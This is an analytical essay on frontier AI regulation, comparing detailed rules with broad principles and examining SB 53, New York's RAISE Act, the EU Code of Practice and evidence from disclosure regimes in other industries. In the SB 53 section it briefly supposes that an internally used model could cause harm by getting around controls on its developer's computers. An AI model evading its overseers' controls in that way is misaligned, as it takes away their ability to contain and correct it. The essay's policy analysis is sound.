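Detailed rules cost more to write and less to apply, so the choice depends partly on how those costs compare. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when officials work out what the law requires. They do this before anyone acts if the law is a rule, whereas a regulator or court does it afterwards, case by case, if the law is a standard, his word for what AI policy writers call a principle. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also counts the costs to private parties, who have to find out what the law means for them.

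A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let *D* be the cost of drafting the rule, *T* the number of years it stays valid, *n* the number of cases a year, and *r* and *s* the costs of applying a rule and a standard to one case. If drafting a standard costs nothing, the rule costs *D* + *nTr* over its life and the standard costs *nTs*. The rule is cheaper only when

*T* > *D* / (*n* × (*s* − *r*)).

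Suppose drafting costs 10 units and the rule saves 1 unit per case.

| Cases a year | How long the rule must stay valid to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| 5 (five developers, one case each) | More than 2 years |
| 20 (five developers, four model releases each) | More than 6 months |
| 5,000 (5,000 firms, one case each) | More than about 18 hours |

The small number of frontier developers doesn't settle whether a detailed rule is worth drafting. With five cases a year, a rule that goes out of date after 18 months saves 7.5 units and costs 10 to draft, so it isn't worth it. But the second row counts each model release as a case, and the same five firms then generate enough cases for the rule to recover its drafting cost in six months. The saving per case could also be much larger than 1 unit, since judging whether a developer took reasonable care may occupy scarce specialists for months. If the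 saving is 5 units, five cases a year are enough to recover the cost in about five months.

The formula leaves out the harm done when a rule requires the wrong thing. Let *e* be the extra expected harm per case from using the rule instead of the standard. The condition becomes *T* > *D* / (*n* × (*s* − *r* − *e*)), and if *e* is as large as the saving, the rule never pays for itself. If the saving is 1 unit, a rule that raises the chance of a million-unit disaster by one in a million per case cancels it. For catastrophic risks, *e* therefore matters far more than the cost of paperwork. It can also be negative, if firms would have interpreted a standard so loosely that the rule prevents harm.

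The formula makes other simplifications, and correcting them would sometimes favour rules and sometimes standards. A regulator's first decisions under a standard guide later ones, so *s* tends to fall over time. Firms know their own costs better than officials do and can exaggerate them. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to act in line with a rule published in advance than with a standard whose content is decided later, which favours rules. The formula also assumes that a good rule is available for a price, which wasn't true of some of the AI Act's technical standards.

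### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues offer a method that takes more of this into account. They choose the level of detail separately for each requirement and for legislation, regulation and voluntary technical standards. They use four questions to set the maximum detail a requirement should have, and four more to help decide who should supply that detail.

The table applies the eight questions to two of the nine safety practices they discuss: a safety framework, which they call a responsible capability scaling policy, and a channel for outsiders to report flaws in a developer's systems. Some answers come from their analysis, and others are inferences from it.

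| Question | Safety framework | Channel for reporting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risks? | Poorly, and the risks change fast | Well for ordinary software flaws, less well for flaws in models |
| Is it clear what would reduce them? | No, experts disagree about safeguards | Yes for software; for models, often not |
| How important is legal certainty? | Less important, as developers are few and rich | Very important to researchers who fear legal action |
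| Do firms' interests match the public's? | Only partly | Partly: firms want to fix flaws but may not want publicity |
| Who has the expertise? | Mostly the developers | Many organisations for software, mostly developers for models |
| How often will the details change? | Often | Seldom for software, more often for models |
| Do the rule-writers' interests match the public's? | Industry may dominate standards bodies | The same concern, but there is established practice to compare with |
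| Can higher bodies supervise lower ones? | Only with access to company information | Fairly easily for software |

The answers support a law that requires developers to have a safety framework, states the framework's purpose and lists its main parts, but lets developers choose the thresholds and tests. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. California's SB 53 has roughly this level of detail.

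Rules for the reporting channel need two levels of detail. Companies have long paid outsiders who find flaws in ordinary software, so a law could require them to protect researchers who report such flaws, state which flaws they want reported and what they pay, and let researchers publish after a fixed number of days. A publication deadline could do harm if the flaw lets people bypass a model's safeguards, because the developer may not know how to fix it in time. For those flaws, the minimum requirement would be to accept reports, respond promptly where possible and protect the people who make them.

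Schuett and colleagues pair their broad requirements with intrusive oversight. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing it. Regulators would have the power to investigate and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent bodies would test models and check whether companies followed their own policies. A legislature that adopts the broad requirements without the oversight leaves out the part of the proposal that developers will find harder to accept.

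### Seven assumptions, two years on

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if any of them is wrong. They published in 2024, so we can check the assumptions against events since then.

Two of the assumptions have held up well: that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4 were useful for only a short time, which is evidence for both.

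The assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety practices looks too strong when it comes to testing. METR and Epoch AI built some of the most widely used measures of AI progress, and neither trains frontier models. METR also came up with the original idea for the safety policies that developers later adopted. Developers still have the advantage in work that needs full access to a model, such as changing how it is trained.

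Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's. OpenAI provided some evidence for this in April 2025, when it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to disclose the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, a company that writes its own rules can relax them in response to competition, which is harder to do with a rule set by a legislature.

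The assumption that regulators lack expertise is less true than it was. The UK's AI Security Institute now publishes its own measurements of what frontier models can do, although it is a research body without a regulator's powers. In the EU, however, the national authorities for high-risk systems weren't ready on time.

The assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules matters much more. Nothing in the past two years has tested it directly, and the benchmark failures give some reason to doubt it. The programmers who screened SWE-bench Verified had full access to the problems and still approved faulty ones. Such faults would be harder for a regulator to spot when reading a developer's account of its own tests.

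Finally, they assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. This assumption seems reasonable for companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, but not for the many smaller firms that the EU's high-risk duties cover.

### What duties to plan have achieved

SB 53 relies mostly on a management-based rule, so it matters whether such rules change what firms do. The best-known evidence comes from pollution regulation. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws adopted by 14 American states in the 1990s that required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to plan reductions. Massachusetts required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out.

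Bennear used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those that were subject to these laws with those that weren't. Plants that were required to plan reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more, and they were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. So requiring firms to plan can change their behaviour even where the law leaves the decision to them.

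The case is favourable for two reasons. First, a plant that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money, so some managers probably found that the plan paid for itself, whereas a frontier developer that delays a release to add safeguards usually loses money. Second, the plants reported their releases every year, which gave Bennear figures to compare, although the figures were self-reported and measured weight, which is a poor guide to toxicity. There is no yearly figure for AI catastrophes avoided, so a regulator could watch safety frameworks get longer for years without learning whether the risk had fallen.

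SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law in one respect, because a large developer must follow the framework it writes. This requirement may improve compliance, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

### The case for detailed rules

Supporters of detailed rules can agree with nearly all of the criticism of box-ticking above and still prefer such rules, because a broad duty lets the firm decide what safety means. A developer that sets its own thresholds can keep every promise and still expose the public to a risk people would never have accepted. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles shift responsibility towards firms and can leave gaps in accountability. When a legislature bans a specific practice or requires a specific safeguard, it makes the decision itself, and voters know who is responsible.

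Limited expertise can also be a reason to prefer detailed rules. An agency without the staff to write a good rule may also lack the staff to win a dispute over reasonable care with a company that employs the leading specialists. But it can prove whether the company filed a report within 15 days. Enforcement is cheaper when nobody disputes what the law requires, and a credible threat of a small penalty may deter companies more than a large penalty that the agency is afraid to pursue.

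Detailed rules also put every developer under the same obligation on the same day. Under a broad principle, the developer with the loosest interpretation spends the least and releases first, which puts pressure on more careful developers to follow. Specific requirements protect firms from officials who favour one company over another, a serious worry when there are only a few developers and each has political weight. They also help a safety engineer who wants to delay a release, because citing a legal requirement puts her in a stronger position than offering a personal view of what is reasonable.

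The nursing-home study supports the case for detailed rules more than its admirers tend to notice. Braithwaite and Braithwaite think broad standards depend on a community that cares about the goal and keeps talking about it, and warn that without one, such standards lead to "unchecked domination". Australia had such a community, at least for a while, but frontier AI has a few companies racing each other and governments that disagree about whether to regulate them at all.

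Detailed rules can still work in the industry's favour. American nursing-home operators were among those who asked for more specific rules, because they would then have less reason to complain about inconsistent treatment and could prepare the right documents. Firms that can afford lawyers to find the gaps also benefit from long, precise laws. A short list of rules with an obvious purpose avoids much of this advantage to industry.

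Schuett and colleagues would consider a more rule-based approach if effective safety measures existed, if people outside the developers could improve on them, and if legal certainty were a priority. They don't think frontier AI as a whole meets these conditions yet, but some requirements come close. Rules can already be fairly specific about who can copy model weights, what information developers must give the government, when they must report, and how outside researchers are protected. Detailed rules on how to test for dangerous capabilities or which training method to use are much harder to justify.

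For requirements in between, a legislature could set a prescriptive rule as a minimum under a broader duty, such as requiring every developer to run a named test and also to look for dangers the test would miss. This works only if passing the test is no defence for a developer that ignored those other dangers. The AI Act's presumption in favour of systems built to approved technical standards gives companies more certainty, but it also lets a firm stop once it has met the standard.

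## Disclosure rules: what developers must publish and how that is meant to work

Legislators who doubt they can write good safety rules can require developers to write their own and publish them. California did this after a more demanding bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rented out computing power would have had to identify their customers. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

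In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed only at size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were changing quickly and that any framework had to keep up with the technology. But he agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

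The law he signed a year later, SB 53, answers the second objection much better than the first. It keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier duties, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model is still not covered. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. The big change was in what covered companies must do.

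### Trust but verify

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The study produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any particular bill. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the bill was meant to put the report's recommendations into law.

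Bommasani and colleagues start from what an international panel of scientists called the evidence dilemma. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with the added difficulty that capabilities may jump while governments are still waiting.

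Bommasani and colleagues favour policies that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to publish their risk assessments. If the risks turn out to be minor, the requirement will have added little work, because the companies already do most of it for their own purposes. If the risks are serious, officials learn of them earlier and can write better rules. Bommasani and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". Governments rely on developers' expertise and let them describe their own practices. Outsiders then check the descriptions using independent tests, reports of harm after release, and accounts from staff, who are legally protected when they speak up.

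Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of other industries that disclosure is not enough if nobody can check it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they emphasised doubt. The first warning that American regulators required on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", without the evidence behind it. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly described such forecasts as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

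They don't reject detailed rules in general, either. They cite California's building code as one success, though they describe it as extremely prescriptive. It limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, for example, and homes still get built every day. But builders and engineers arrived at those numbers through a lot of trial and error, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. CSIS reports that in July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. The law now requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and report how involved they were with each new model, but a developer that didn't involve any can comply by saying so.

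### What SB 53 requires

The duties start with the safety framework. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover in it. They include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights, as well as how the company takes account of national and international standards, who in the company makes sure that staff follow the framework, and how the company would respond to a critical safety incident. The framework must also cover the danger from models that the company uses only internally. Such a model could cause harm before any customer had access to it, for instance by getting around the controls on the developer's own computers.

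The developer must publish the framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Frontier developers must then publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. Every report must include seven facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and whatever else they did to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model.

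A developer may black out passages of its framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require it to send that version to anyone, so California officials will normally read the same redacted version as everyone else.

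To keep developers honest, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework.

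The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face it, which earns just above $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### Changing the content without changing the law

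The table separates what the legislature fixed from what it left to developers.

| Part of SB 53 | Fixed by the statute | Chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ten topics | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and level of detail |
| Review | At least once a year | Whether to change anything |
| Material changes | Publication with reasons within 30 days | What to change, and in which direction |
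| Transparency report | Seven facts, plus four summaries from large developers | What the summaries contain and how long they are |
| Risks from internal use | A regular summary to the state | The schedule, if it is reasonable, and the content |

The middle column is an undemanding checklist. An inspector can tick off the ten topics and the seven facts without understanding the model. The compute threshold that decides which companies the law covers will go out of date, but few of the other items will. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make rules, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, but legislators settled for the yearly recommendations.

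Developers can change their frameworks quickly, without waiting for the legislature. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that correctly answers more than 60 of 300 questions on pathogens. Once every new model passes that mark, the developer can switch to trials with human novices and publish the new framework with its reasons for the change.

A developer can use the same freedom to raise the threshold from 60 questions to 250. It would have to publish a justification, but no official has to accept it. The law also appears to allow a company to relax its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later, though an attentive reader might notice signs of the change in the transparency report published with the model.

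I think this is the drawback of flexibility. A legislature that wants safety rules to keep up with AI has to let somebody change them quickly, and California gave that power to developers. It could have required them to give notice before weakening their frameworks, while still letting them tighten safeguards immediately.

### What the public sees and what only the regulator sees

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a stricter bill but ended up close to SB 53. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's publication duties almost word for word, including the ten topics and the grounds for redaction. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. This gives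 New York officials a better argument against a vague framework.

Regulators may also be able to say how much detail developers' disclosures need. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's financial regulator and gives it the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state's requirements could therefore become more specific without another vote in the legislature.

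In Europe, developers disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory gives its full safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

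| Document | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Public summary | Public summary | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Assessment of risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary to the new state office | No separate public document |
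| Incident reports | Confidential; anonymised totals each year from 2027 | Confidential; anonymised totals each year from 2028 | To the regulator |

In both states, officials see little about a released model that a journalist can't see. The extra information they get is about internal use and incidents, and both states exempt it from public records laws. California lets developers send the internal-use summaries on a schedule they set themselves instead of every three months, but in New York the office has to agree to the schedule.

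Each arrangement depends on a different reader. The European one works if the AI Office's staff can understand a long technical report and are willing to act on it. They have more power to act than their American counterparts. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures available to the Commission from August 2026. But if the staff are overworked or timid, few people outside the office will know enough to complain.

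California's arrangement depends on outsiders reading the documents. Bommasani and colleagues prefer publication in many cases because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments are short of staff. But some facts, such as the exact way to defeat a safeguard, are too dangerous to publish. A law could require a public summary and also give the regulator the full text, and it's a little odd that neither state did so for safety frameworks.

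### How publication could change what developers do

Publishing a document doesn't make a model safer, and critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces real improvement. Bommasani and colleagues respond that somebody needs a concrete plan for using what developers publish. Six groups could put pressure on a developer, and they need different things from the documents.

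**Customers** could choose the more careful company. A bank comparing two models might read both transparency reports and buy from the developer with better safeguards. This is the weakest route for catastrophic risks, because the victims of a biological attack may not have bought anything. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, people can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. Governments are more promising customers, since they buy a lot of software and would have to deal with a catastrophe.

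**Investors** would care about poor safety if it threatened their returns. They could charge a reckless developer more for capital or press its board to change course. But they would have to expect large losses, and a $1 million fine is too small to matter. The losses would have to come from lawsuits, lost business or the prospect of stricter laws. An investor who expects an early release to be profitable could read the developer's published framework and complain that the safeguards are too slow.

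Published frameworks can support two kinds of lawsuit. The Attorney General can sue a developer that broke its framework, but needs evidence of what staff did, because the framework contains only what the company said they would do. Someone injured by a model could also sue for negligence and cite a rival's framework to show that better precautions were possible. Bommasani and colleagues argue that careful companies benefit from this, because documented and independently verified practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits. However, private suits usually start after the harm. The American tobacco settlement, worth an estimated $200 billion or more in its first 25 years, came in 1998, 34 years after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer.

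**Rival firms** might compete on safety once everyone can compare their practices, which Bommasani and colleagues call a "race to the top". This requires comparable documents, but SB 53 prescribes topics and not units of measurement. Two companies could both promise extra safeguards for "high-risk" models and mean very different things. The race also requires someone to reward the safer firms. Otherwise, a company that reads its rivals' frameworks may just learn how little it can get away with. OpenAI has warned that it might adjust its requirements in response to a rival, which shows how such information can push standards down.

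(Legislators could demand more uniform documents, but American free speech law limits what they can make a company say. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty when the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A release date clearly qualifies. A company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe might not.)

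Staff can see better than any outsider whether a company keeps its promises. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal. SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers, so an engineer who knows that her team skipped a promised test can report a violation of the law. She also needs protection from retaliation, which SB 53 gives to some employees. Finally, the company's framework must be specific enough for her to identify a breach, for example by listing the trials it will complete before release rather than promising to test its models thoroughly.

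**Legislators** could use the documents to write better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, treats generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policies as a central aim of the law. Legislators would have to read the evidence, agree on what it means and pass new laws while it is still relevant. The delays in Europe's high-risk rules suggest that passing them in time may be difficult.

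Disclosure rules also offer little help in an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that transparency and verification may reveal an imminent catastrophe without giving anyone the authority to respond. The advocacy group wants any federal law to let government experts plan for such a case and act on it. SB 53 has no provision for stopping a release. If a transparency report revealed that a model was extremely dangerous, and the developer had followed its own framework, California would need authority under another law to stop the release.

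Of the six, I would rely most on staff and the Attorney General, because they can act before a disaster and don't depend on the market rewarding caution. But they can only hold a developer to what it promised, so they are most effective against a company that writes a demanding framework and then ignores it. If a company promised very little, the pressure would have to come from customers, investors or new legislation, where the incentives are less reliable.

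### Anthropic's case for transparency

Some of the companies that would have to publish these documents support the idea. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), published while California was debating SB 53, argues that governments should not impose rigid standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic proposed transparency as an interim step while governments and companies agree on good standards, which might take months or years.

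Anthropic's proposal would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which Anthropic said would give employees a clear violation to report, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect them. It suggested example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. The revenue threshold would have covered smaller companies than SB 53's heavier duties do.

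SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4 were useful only briefly, which supports the argument about pace, but only as a reason not to write particular tests into law. The argument doesn't count against rules on protecting model weights, which are more durable and which Anthropic's proposal also lacks. CSIS found security measures in every other framework it compared, and counted the proposal among the two lightest of the nine frameworks.

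Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It acknowledged that the required framework would resemble its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards should increase with its models' capabilities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies. Anthropic already did most of what such a law would require, so it would have little to change, while any competitor that did less would have to take on the extra work. The law would also make stricter rules less urgent. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and praised it for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

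None of this makes the proposal wrong. A company that already publishes its safety rules has a legitimate complaint if its rivals can save money by not publishing theirs, and Anthropic rightly noted that a legal duty would stop developers from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. But Anthropic's support is weak evidence that such a law is strict enough. The circle of experts who could give policymakers a second opinion is also small. For example, Cuéllar, who helped lead the California study, has since gone to work for Anthropic.

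## What disclosure has achieved, and where it falls short

Governments have for decades required firms in older industries to publish unflattering facts, so there is some evidence on what disclosure does. For many years, the best-known success was the hygiene grade posted in restaurant windows.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a card with their grade from its existing health inspections. The rule took effect in January 1998, although some cities within the county adopted it later.

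*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Scores rose by about 5 per cent. Revenue had previously been unrelated to hygiene scores, but after the cards appeared, an A grade brought in 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

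The fall in admissions was the most important evidence, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade cost owners money, whereas fewer sick people would suggest that the kitchens were cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world went on to adopt restaurant grades. According to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified.

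Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26.

The longer records showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before the grade cards arrived. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995, so it covered the recovery but not the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

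Jin and Leslie's reasoning can be written as a subtraction:

effect of grades = (change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California, for foodborne illness) − (the same difference, for other digestive illness)

This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected the whole state, or all digestive illness in Los Angeles, but not those of an outbreak of foodborne illness concentrated in one region. Ho and colleagues also found that Jin and Leslie had left a term out of their statistical model. Leaving it out amounted to assuming that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, which they did not.

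The table shows three of Ho and colleagues' estimates for compulsory cards, converted to approximate percentages. All use the original years, 1995 to 1999, and compare Los Angeles with the rest of California.

| Method | Estimated change in foodborne admissions |
|---|---|
| Jin and Leslie's model, with rebuilt data | 27% fall |
| Missing term added | 18% fall |
| Missing term added, and campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, included | 10% fall, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

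The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last estimate runs from a fall of about 23 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent. An effect as large as the original one is still possible, so the estimate doesn't prove that the cards failed.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to California as a whole. They reported that the decline was pronounced compared with central and northern California but not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation because admissions started falling years before the first card went up.

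Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it is still likely that customers used the grades. But without the illness finding, it's hard to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from generous inspectors. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) summarises its findings as grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

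### Publishing pollution figures

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to AI disclosure, because firms report on themselves. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and anyone can look up the figures, but the disclosure law doesn't require factories to release less.

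*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies named in the first release of data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest share price drops later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is fairly good evidence that publication changed what firms did, or at least what they reported.

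The reported figures are less reliable than the share prices. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings. That comparison was possible because the government had its own instruments, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for the risk from an AI model.

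### When disclosure works

In both cases, the information was simple enough to understand and similar enough across firms to compare, and readers could act on it by choosing another restaurant or selling shares. The documents that California's SB 53 requires are much harder to understand, compare and act on.

| | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | SB 53 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers get | One grade | The weight of each chemical released | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |
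| Can they compare firms? | Yes, if inspectors are consistent | Roughly, since some chemicals are more toxic than others | With difficulty, since developers choose their own thresholds and tests |
| Who can use it | Diners | Investors and neighbours | Mainly specialists, staff and the Attorney General |
| Who supplies the facts | Government inspectors | The firms | The developers |

A legislature could make the AI documents easier to compare by requiring every developer to publish its score on the same test. But officials would have to choose the test and replace it when it went out of date. Leaving developers free to change their methods makes comparison somewhat harder for readers.

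Firms can also game a common score. Leslie warned in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong. That has happened in medicine. Ho and colleagues cite research which concluded that publishing heart surgery results left patients worse off overall because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated.

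SB 53 requires large AI developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out, so a developer could report fewer worrying results by choosing less thorough tests for dangerous capabilities. If one developer reports three worrying results and another reports none, readers can't tell which model is safer without knowing how thoroughly each company tested.

### What AI developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford have scored AI developers' disclosures since October 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the wages it pays for data labour. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition assessed ten developers, and the second, six months later, assessed 14 developers on the same indicators.

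| Edition | Developers | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports, which included new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Researchers revised the indicators and added companies |

Asking developers directly seems to explain much of the rise in 2024. On average, each developer released previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 indicators. The only incentive was a better score in a university's ranking, so some companies will disclose a lot when somebody asks specific questions and publishes the answers.

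The average score fell 18 points in 2025, and some of that fall must reflect changes in the indicators and the companies covered. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but the two scores are based on partly different indicators. The averages alone don't show how much of the overall fall came from these changes.

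The differences between companies in 2025 are more reliable, because the researchers scored them all on the same indicators. IBM came top, and the best group averaged around 75 points, the middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15 (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the page that presents the results, shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did considerably better than the rest, with about five times as many points on the inputs used to build a model. This may be because business customers ask harder questions than the public does, but four companies are too few to be sure.

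Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because there are no strong industry-wide incentives. That supports making disclosure compulsory. Many firms will withhold even information as simple as a restaurant grade if they can. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to take part in its grading scheme, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of inspections there led to a grade online.

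The 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they reflect what companies disclosed voluntarily and can't be used to judge whether the law has worked. They also cover many topics that have little to do with catastrophes, such as a model's economic impact, so a company could score well and still run weak tests for biological risk.

According to the index, the amount of computation used in training was among the things companies were least open about. This is a problem for regulators because that amount determines whether the state laws apply to a company.

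### Developers can rewrite their promises

Supporters and critics of SB 53 agree that it is only a beginning, but they disagree about how far a developer's own promises can be relied on. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national law.

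In February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new version centers on published plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports.

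The argument for the change is that a pause by one developer could leave the public no safer. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from companies with weaker safeguards, and the company that stopped will have less money and influence to improve matters.

The argument against making a pause conditional on rivals' behavior is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back. A company with a long lead loses little by stopping for a few months, but one in a close race is under pressure to cut corners, and that is when outsiders would most want an earlier commitment to bind it. If every developer makes its caution depend on its rivals, they can all become less cautious together without any of them having chosen to.

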